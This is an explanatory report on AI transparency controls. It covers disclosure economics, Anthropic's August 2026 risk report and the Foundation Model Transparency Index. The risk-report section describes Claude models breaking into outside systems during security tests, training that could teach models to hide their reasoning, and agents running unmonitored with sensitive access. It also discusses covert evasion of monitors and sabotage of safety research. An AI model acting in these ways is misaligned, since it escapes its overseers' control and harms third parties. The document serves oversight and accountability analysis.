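# Transparency and accountability controls for AI: risk disclosure, incident reporting and third-party access

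## What these controls are and how they are meant to work

Transparency and accountability controls for AI are practices and rules for giving information about an AI system and its developer to outsiders who can check it and respond. They include the documents a company publishes with a new model, the notice it sends to a government office after something goes wrong, and the access it gives outside testers. Laws require some of these controls, and companies adopt others by choice or by contract. Most of the recent debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them.

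These controls exist because the developer holds the evidence about risk and the people exposed to the risk do not. A frontier developer runs the tests for dangerous abilities, sees how a model behaves in internal use before release, and keeps the logs when a safeguard fails. Everyone else sees only the product and what the company chooses to publish. Other industries have the same imbalance. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of American disclosure laws on matters from food labels to toxic pollution, describes it as inevitable because a producer always has exclusive access to some facts about its products and strong reasons to keep many of them confidential. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors uncover some of this information, but none of them can compel a company to disclose it.

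### Six kinds of control

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has drafted a taxonomy of AI risk mitigations, meaning actions organisations can take to make a harm less likely or less severe. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) draws on 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including the International AI Safety Report, a US government guide to generative AI and a California bill. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations from these documents. They first grouped the mitigations from four documents, then tried the groups on a new document and changed them where something did not fit, and went through this three times. The resulting taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories. Sixteen mitigations, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any of them. The researchers had hoped to use language models for much of the extraction, but the models missed some mitigations, merged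 others and made a few up, so people did the work.

Transparency and accountability is one of the four categories, and it has six subcategories.

| Kind of control | What it gives outsiders | Example | Mitigations | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System documentation | A description of the system, its uses and its limits | A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards | 37 | 10 |
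| Risk disclosure | The developer's view of the dangers and its plans for them | A public summary of a risk assessment | 44 | 11 |
| Incident reporting | An account of harms, security breaches and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) | A compulsory notice after a breach | 30 | 11 |
| Governance disclosure | An account of how the company makes and oversees decisions about risk | A published safety strategy | 24 | 9 |
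| Third-party system access | Controlled use of the system for testing and research | A programme that gives researchers access to a model | 19 | 7 |
| User rights and recourse | A way to learn that AI was involved, to complain and to seek a remedy | An appeal against an automated decision | 19 | 5 |

The six counts add up to 173, although Saeri and colleagues print a total of 171, about a fifth of all the mitigations. The counts also depend heavily on how finely each source document divides its advice. Two documents, the US guide and a British government paper, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations. The number of documents that mention a control is therefore a more reliable measure, and it ranges from eleven of the 13 for risk disclosure to seven for giving outsiders access to the system. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency does not show importance or adoption. It also does not show whether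 a control works, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks people who use its data to keep frequency separate from effectiveness.

The borders of the category are also somewhat arbitrary. An audit by an outside firm falls under "testing and auditing", in a different category, while the access the auditor needs falls under transparency. Whistleblower protection falls under governance, though an incident may become known only through a whistleblower.

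### Four audiences

The effect of disclosing information depends on who receives it. The widest audience is the public, including customers, journalists, academics and voters. They can take their business elsewhere, embarrass the company or press lawmakers to act, but they can rarely check what they read and have no right to a reply. Attackers and competitors can also read public disclosures, which gives a company a fair reason to leave out detail, though it can also use this as an excuse.

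A regulator can ask follow-up questions, compare companies in confidence and, where the law provides for it, impose penalties. Under California's SB 53, certain incident reports go to the state. Mortgage lending shows how regulators can use disclosures. A 1975 US law requires banks to disclose their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. According to Fung and colleagues, regulators used the figures when banks asked permission to merge, and advocacy groups used them to bargain with individual banks. But regulators can also do nothing with what they receive. Fung and colleagues write that for much of the twentieth century, most such information went to Washington or a state capital and stayed in the files.

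An AI company that is warned of a flaw in another company's system can look for the same flaw in its own systems and repair it, which neither the public nor a regulator can do. It can act within hours if the warning contains enough technical detail. However, it has no authority over the company that sends the warning and competes with it.

The fourth audience is a third-party evaluator under contract, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims, as the non-profit METR has done at Anthropic. Such an evaluator can compare a claim with the evidence behind it, but it cannot order the company to change anything. It may see and say only what the contract allows. Some contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove non-public information from the evaluator's report. The developer may also pay for the work. Economists have long studied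 whether certifiers report accurately, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, covers this question among others.

### Levels of access

Outsiders who want to check a developer's claims can have very different levels of access, listed below roughly from least to most.

1. **The public product**, together with whatever the company has published.
2. **Special black-box access.** The outsider still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but can try several versions of the model, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities behind its words.
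3. **Grey-box access**, which adds a partial view of the model's inner workings.
4. **Unreleased models**, including those that only the company's own staff use.
5. **Internal records**, such as incident logs and unredacted safety cases (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use).
6. **Staff**, whom the outsider can interview about what happens in practice.

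Real arrangements combine these levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four grades of audit, each with more access than the one before and supporting a more confident conclusion. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and combines special black-box access with a little non-public information about the system. The next takes at least months and adds grey-box access, extensive internal documents, some continuous monitoring and interviews with staff from several departments.

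An auditor's level of access limits what they can honestly conclude. Auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance, a fairly confident opinion, from the weaker "limited" assurance. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a company's own auditors can offer only limited assurance if their access falls below some minimum, and they can assess what a policy intends but not whether it works. Internal auditors normally expect to see everything they need. An outsider with less access can conclude less, however skilled they are.

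### From information to changed conduct

Disclosure reduces risk only if someone reacts to the published information and the company cares about the reaction. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that compel disclosure to reach a specific goal, often where ordinary rules, taxes or subsidies are impractical. The US federal government adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005, according to a count by the same three scholars reported in The American Prospect.

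A conventional safety standard tells a company what to do. Disclosure leaves that open and relies on a chain of events, which Fung and colleagues call the "action cycle". For an AI developer it would go like this:

1. The developer produces the information, for instance by testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks.
2. It releases the result, because a law or a contract requires it or because it chooses to.
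3. Somebody outside notices the result and understands it.
4. That person or body acts: a customer picks another model, or a regulator opens an inquiry.
5. The developer notices, decides that the reaction affects its own goals, and changes what it does.

The standard example of successful disclosure is a rule Los Angeles County adopted in 1997, which required restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, A, B or C. The inspector produces the information, so the restaurant cannot distort it. Customers see the grade at the door, when they are choosing where to eat, and need no training to read it. An early study by Jin and Leslie found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved.

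Disclosure was less successful for hospital errors. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and several states made hospitals disclose them. Fung and colleagues found these systems ineffective, for several reasons. It takes an expert investigation to tell an error from an unlucky outcome. Few people witness an error, so a hospital that doesn't report one is unlikely to be found out. Patients who could read a hospital's report card mostly ignored it and asked their doctor or family instead, and many had no choice of hospital anyway. AI incidents look much more like hospital errors than like dirty kitchens, because the witnesses are usually the developer's employees and it can take weeks to establish what a model did and why.

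A disclosure policy can change behaviour in ways that don't serve its goal. Fung and colleagues separate a policy's effects, meaning any visible change in behaviour, from its effectiveness, meaning progress toward its goal. When American factories had to disclose their toxic releases in pounds, journalists wrote about the "worst polluters" by weight. Manufacturers cut the reported weight, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others changed only how they estimated their releases. Similarly, an AI developer could train its model to do well on a published safety test without making the model safer.

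However, a disclosure requirement sometimes changes a company's behaviour before anyone reads the disclosure. The same manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, because they expected a bad reception. A developer that knows it must publish a test result may likewise fix the problem before publishing. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that nobody reads system cards, though it depends on the company expecting them to be read.

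Transparency policies have a mixed record. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen American and international policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

### Would companies disclose without a rule?

The first two links of the chain, production and release, might not need a law. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) independently made this case, which economists call the "unraveling" argument.

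Five hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, sell similar AI models. Each has tested its own model, and the true safety scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which, and they will pay one dollar for each point of safety they expect. If all five companies stay silent, customers can only assume the average score of 50, so every company gets $50.

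Alder publishes its score because proof of it would earn $90 instead of $50. The four silent companies now average 40, so customers lower their offer to $40. Birch might have accepted $50, but publishing would earn it $70 instead of $40, so it publishes too. Cedar and then Dogwood publish for the same reason.

| Company | True score | Price for silence when its turn comes | Gain from publishing |
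|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | $50 | $40 |
| Birch | 70 | $40 | $30 |
| Cedar | 50 | $30 | $20 |
| Dogwood | 30 | $20 | $10 |
| Elm | 10 | $10 | $0 |

Elm gains nothing by publishing, but it gains nothing by silence either, because customers can now work out its score.

The result holds even without competition. In Grossman's example, a single seller of boxed apples may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the promise, the seller does best to state the true number. If this held for AI, a law compelling disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

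It holds only under three strong conditions: disclosure must cost next to nothing, buyers must be able to check it, and they must know that the seller has the information. Each condition can fail, and the five companies are examples of the consequences.

Testing takes staff and computing time, and a published weakness can help attackers, competitors and opposing lawyers. If publishing costs a company $25 in all, Alder and Birch still publish because they gain $40 and $30. Cedar would spend $25 to gain $20, so it stays silent, as do Dogwood and Elm. Customers pay each of the three $30. Elm then collects three times what its model is worth to customers, while Cedar, with a middling model, gets no credit for being better than Elm.

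If customers cannot verify a score, the process never starts. Elm can claim a 90 as easily as Alder can, so customers ignore these claims and pay everyone $50. If building a model that safe costs Alder more than $50, Alder will cut corners or leave the market. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after the used-car market, where owners of good cars keep them because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. An evaluator with enough access can start the process by making Alder's claim believable.

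Partial verification is a problem because a system card can report dozens of true results and omit the unfavourable ones. Milgrom modelled a seller who has many facts and a buyer who can absorb only a few. The seller reports the most favourable few, and the buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Real readers are often less suspicious. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) notes that companies can be selective about what they include in voluntary model cards, and that in food labelling the makers of healthier products tend to disclose while the makers of unhealthy ones often do not.

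The third condition, that the audience knows the information exists, is the easiest to overlook. Customers who have never heard of a safety score do not treat its absence as a bad sign. They go on paying $50 to any silent company, so Dogwood and Elm do better by saying nothing. Doubt about whether a company ran the test has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose customers think each company has an even chance of never having tested its model. A silent company might then have a bad result or no result at all, and on these numbers customers would pay it about $41. That is still more than Dogwood or Elm would get by publishing. This doubt also gives a company a reason not to test, or at least to keep its testing secret. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a firm whose customers may not realise that an ingredient can be harmful, and find that the firm is more likely to disclose when more customers already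 know of the risk.

The example also fits poorly with the risks that worry people most about frontier models, because the dollar per point is only what safety is worth to the customer. If a model helps a stranger build a weapon, the victims may never have bought anything from the company, and their losses do not affect the price that Alder or Elm can charge. Fung and colleagues make a similar point about chemical plants: a company may cut its pollution to protect its reputation, but neighbours moving away are unlikely to make it do so, since their leaving does not affect its profits. However good the disclosure, customers' choices will do little about these risks, so the pressure has to come from regulators, courts or public opinion.

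## A published risk report: Anthropic's report of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report. In it, the company argues that its models, including some that only its own staff can use, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report's likely readers are regulators, journalists, researchers and rival developers, since few customers will study it before choosing a chatbot.

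### From model cards to risk reports

The risk report descends from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a few pages with each trained model, describing its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. One example card covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and broke down its error rates by age and sex. Developers of large language models later adopted a longer form, the system card. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

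Companies normally publish a model card when they release a model to the public, but sometimes the card comes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on its significant new models. If staff have already been using a model for months, even a card published on release day comes too late to inform people about the risks of that use. METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released.

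Anthropic tried out a document without this limit in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report to practice for duties the company might take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. The first regular report followed in February 2026. A new one is due every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

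Anthropic still publishes system cards alongside its risk reports, and uses the cards to update the reports. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how the new model changed the analysis in the latest risk report at the time. A card can also include findings from outside evaluators. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publishing it in the card.

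OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly organised their disclosures by model. OpenAI reports its tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, and METR published a summary of its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Google DeepMind issued a separate report on tests under its safety framework alongside Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For models in internal use, the closest equivalent to Anthropic's report is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a developer escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Anthropic's report covers more risks, but it is the company's own assessment, while METR is an outside body.

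### The models and the risks

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication. Claude Mythos 5 was then the top model in the company's range. The report revealed two more, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is roughly as capable as Mythos 5, and Model 2 is somewhat better. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that its staff "heavily used" Model 2 to write software and generate training data. Anthropic had no plan to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so the public would not have learned about the company's strongest model from a system card.

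The report deals with catastrophic harm only, under four headings:

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight routes by which this could happen. It raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", and gave recent security incidents as the reason.
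- **Automated AI research.** AI speeds up the development of AI so much that power shifts abruptly within or between countries, or people lose control. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it and rated the risk "low".
- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The concern is a model that gives substantial help to people with only basic technical training.
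- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** The concern here is a model that can take the place of scarce human experts. Anthropic rewrote this threshold between the two reports, and the new wording is narrower.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim critique, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that this list omits cyberattacks. Mowshowitz also objects that the misalignment heading covers only deliberate harm by a model and so excludes disasters caused by careless work. Anthropic's report leaves out the dangers of future models too, except where a current model might corrupt its successors.

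Among the most serious disclosures in the report was a gap in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons because it had not noticed the gap earlier, though the rating went no higher than "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained models in ways that could teach them to hide their reasoning, and that some agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but had a change of mind, mainly because Anthropic made these admissions without having to.

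The public version of the August report is redacted, and METR saw the private version. Anthropic (2025) said that, in the pilot report, it had redacted passages that would help people misuse the models and passages that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the whole pilot report, and Anthropic asked METR whether the cuts were appropriate.

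### The case on misalignment

For misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into parts and argues about each part separately. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to stop. Behaviour counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

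expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards miss

Adding up the results for three kinds of misalignment gives most of the total. Anthropic estimates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across a wide range of situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
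| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low (chance and harm combined) | Low (chance and harm combined) | Low |

The two remaining, smaller parts of the total are the risk of harm by a route outside the eight and the risk of harm from misalignment that somebody created on purpose. Anthropic considers both low.

Nearly all of these estimates depend on what the company calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deceive the people and systems that check on them. The evidence comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is wrong, the models could hide severe misalignment from staff who look for it, so finding none would be very little evidence that it is absent. Anthropic accepts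 that many of its other claims would then fail too.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned across the board, and that safeguards would stop half of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.5% of a full catastrophe. Now suppose that models are good at hiding misalignment. The chance of unnoticed misalignment might rise to 5%, and the safeguards would stop almost nothing, because they rely on noticing it. The expected harm would rise almost tenfold, to nearly 5%, although the chance of misalignment rose only fivefold. Mowshowitz raises the same problem with the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm even from undetected misalignment, arguing that people are unlikely to have done anything about misalignment they haven't detected.

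In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The staff running the tests had believed that the models had no internet access. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz asks why readers should trust Anthropic to notice something subtler. Anthropic's rating partly accounts for this doubt. The individual claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less sure of them.

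METR reviewed this part of the report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether the tests happened as described or whether the monitoring works. According to a section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but still agreed that the risk was low.

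Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. That power makes even a favourable verdict weaker evidence, because readers would never see a review that the company had blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed some wording and details of method but none of their conclusions. METR published criticism of the methodology, which supports this account.

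### Automated research, from claim to verdict

Anthropic's claim about automated research is easier to check, because the threshold is a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. First, overall progress in AI capabilities must be, or look likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, AI's contribution must be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

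Anthropic's evidence was mixed. Its best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because the models scored near the maximum. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, but a company can produce far more code without making discoveries any faster. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, a large improvement on Mythos 5's 50.3%. On the company's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz, who picked out these figures, suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work.

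The company concluded from this evidence that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It said it was less confident in this assessment.

Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a true figure above two was "plausible". METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", would also have fitted a speed-up of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and it is difficult to see what a competitor would have gained from the franker wording.

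METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic had said they had not. The two findings are compatible because the threshold should be crossed before the danger arises. METR had access to the private report and extensive other data for the review. Anthropic could redact non-public information but could not stop METR from disclosing that it had done so. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

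By then Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position. In the documents for its stock-market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

Part of this dispute comes from applying an exact threshold to an uncertain measurement. METR estimated the speed-up at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With that much uncertainty, a company can honestly report that it has not shown the threshold to be crossed, and an outsider can honestly report that it may have been. Which statement the public hears depends on who bears the burden of proof. In August, Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed until shown otherwise, but for an early warning it would be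 safer to treat it as crossed until shown otherwise.

Cotra's arithmetic also suggests that the warning comes rather late. If extra computing power and better methods each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the likely increase in labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, since the easiest ideas have gone. These estimates are very uncertain, but they mean AI could multiply the work of Anthropic's researchers several times before progress reached the company's threshold.

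### Marking one's own work

A company that writes its own risk report chooses which dangers to discuss, where to set the thresholds, which evidence to show and what to redact. Anthropic made all of these choices for its August report. A new threshold for automated research took effect in July, in a revised version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a few weeks later Anthropic judged that it had not crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable, though harder to follow. But he argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it did no harm, because otherwise they will always find a reason to move it. He had earlier objected, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so the arrangement depends on trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with powers over Anthropic's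 board, may ask for an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so.

The usual reply is that a written argument gives critics something to attack. If a developer states only that a model is safe, an outsider can only reply that it might not be. Anthropic numbers its claims, identifies those that other claims depend on, and lists ways it could be wrong, so Mowshowitz could accept one claim, reject another and explain why.

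Criticism has also led to changes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic prepared a revised version. The same happened with the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, and expected the public report to change accordingly.

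But the reply is much stronger for critics who can see the evidence. Mowshowitz read the whole public document closely and still found many of the claims about training hard to evaluate as an outsider. No reader of the public version could have calculated the figure of 1.97, and the most important correction, METR's, depended on private data. Less specialised readers can misunderstand what the report is about. In an otherwise useful news story, SiliconANGLE wrote that the misalignment part of the report dealt with "smaller hazards", when its entire argument is about catastrophic harm.

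In the August report, Anthropic raised its own risk rating, disclosed a model that nobody outside the company could have examined and admitted that a safeguard had failed. The report therefore gives little support to the suspicion that a company will always rate itself favourably. These admissions deserve more weight than the verdict of "low" because they were against Anthropic's interest, but they don't show how much else the company failed to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one case that the company initially missed. Its search in July overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August only because they were gathering material to send to METR. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case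 as serious.

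## Scoring what companies disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic chose what to put in its risk report, so readers can't use the report to judge whether other companies disclose more or less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes that comparison possible. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored AI companies out of 100 by checking what they disclose against a list of 100 items. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The term is broader than "frontier model", and the index also includes companies that make image generators or fairly small models for businesses.

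### How a company earns a point

Each item on the list is called an indicator. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives every indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. A company earns one point or none for each indicator, and the points are added up. Disclosing the water used in training therefore counts as much as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would hold a model back.

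The scoring has four steps:

1. The researchers ask companies to report on their flagship model, indicator by indicator. In 2025 they approached 23 companies and seven agreed. They compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources.
2. Two researchers score each indicator separately and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 their scores matched in 89.4% of 1,300 cases.
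3. Each company receives its provisional scores and has a week to make a first response. It can correct a mistake, clarify an answer or disclose something new. In 2025 companies gained nearly ten points on average at this stage.
4. The researchers publish the final scores and the reports.

A company can earn some points without disclosing the information requested. For example, if it trains its model on rented computers and does not know how much energy they used, it gets the point by saying so and naming the supplier. It usually also gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it explains that obligation clearly.

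One indicator is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty programme that covers the model. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI had published extensive details of its programme and earned the point for o3. Anthropic also had a programme but had not disclosed some of its key terms, so it did not earn the point for Claude 4. The indicator does not measure how many flaws people reported or how many the developer fixed.

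Anthropic still beat OpenAI by 46 points to 35. The two companies had 33 points in common, and Anthropic earned another 13 that OpenAI did not. OpenAI's only other two points were for the bug bounty and for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

### Three editions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies. Meta came first with 54 points and Amazon last with 12, still the lowest score in any edition. The average rose sharply in 2024, then fell in the latest edition, dated December 2025.

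| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who wrote the reports | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) followed, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The best-known American developers were in the middle.

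Companies disclose least about their training data. In 2025 they earned an average of 15% of the points for basic facts such as the size of the data and the languages in it. They earned 25% for information on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a model may have done well on a test because it had already seen the answers. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release.

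Companies have some reasons for withholding this information. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic called the information for 27 indicators proprietary. But IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can choose whether to disclose. IBM perhaps had less reason to withhold information, since its model cost only about $10 million to build and its training methods are presumably worth less to a rival than Google's.

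The three leaders are also alike in selling mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask how the developer made the model.

### Which comparisons over time are fair

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made many of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the changed criteria when it announced the fall.

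The rise between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret, because the indicators were the same, but the procedure was different. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, and in 2024 companies could add facts that they had never published. The researchers may also have missed things in 2023. When they had an AI agent repeat their searches in 2025, it found extra material on an average of 13 indicators per company. (It also missed material on eight that the researchers had found.)

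Following the same companies across editions gives a fairer comparison. Nine were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them lost points. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. All nine were scored on the same new indicators, so stricter questions can't fully explain such different results. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

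The best evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. These comparisons still need some care, because a company can lose a point without refusing to answer a question. Mistral lost one because its flagship model was no longer available for anyone to download, which was a change of business strategy.

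### What safety frameworks contain

The index has only three indicators specifically on accountability inside the company. They cover whether a body reviews models before release, whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments. Companies disclose much more about their governance in their safety frameworks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later did the same. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's list of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some companies, such as Mistral, had promised a framework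 but not published one. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one.

The frameworks share a basic plan:

- **Threats.** The company names the severe harms it will test for, usually including help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks.
- **Tests.** It promises to measure the relevant abilities during training, before release and afterwards, and to try to bring out everything the model can do.
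- **Safeguards.** It describes how it will prevent theft of the model and limit misuse as the model becomes more dangerous.
- **Accountability.** It explains who checks that the company follows its own rules.

Suppose a test finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A good framework would already state which filters and security measures the company needs before release, and who decides whether they are adequate.

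Real frameworks are often vague on these points. According to METR's 2024 version of the comparison, accountability in the three earliest frameworks was largely an intention to explore oversight by a board or by outsiders. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much harsher. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its reviewers found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress is an exception. Without a number, outsiders can hardly tell whether a test result should have triggered stronger safeguards.

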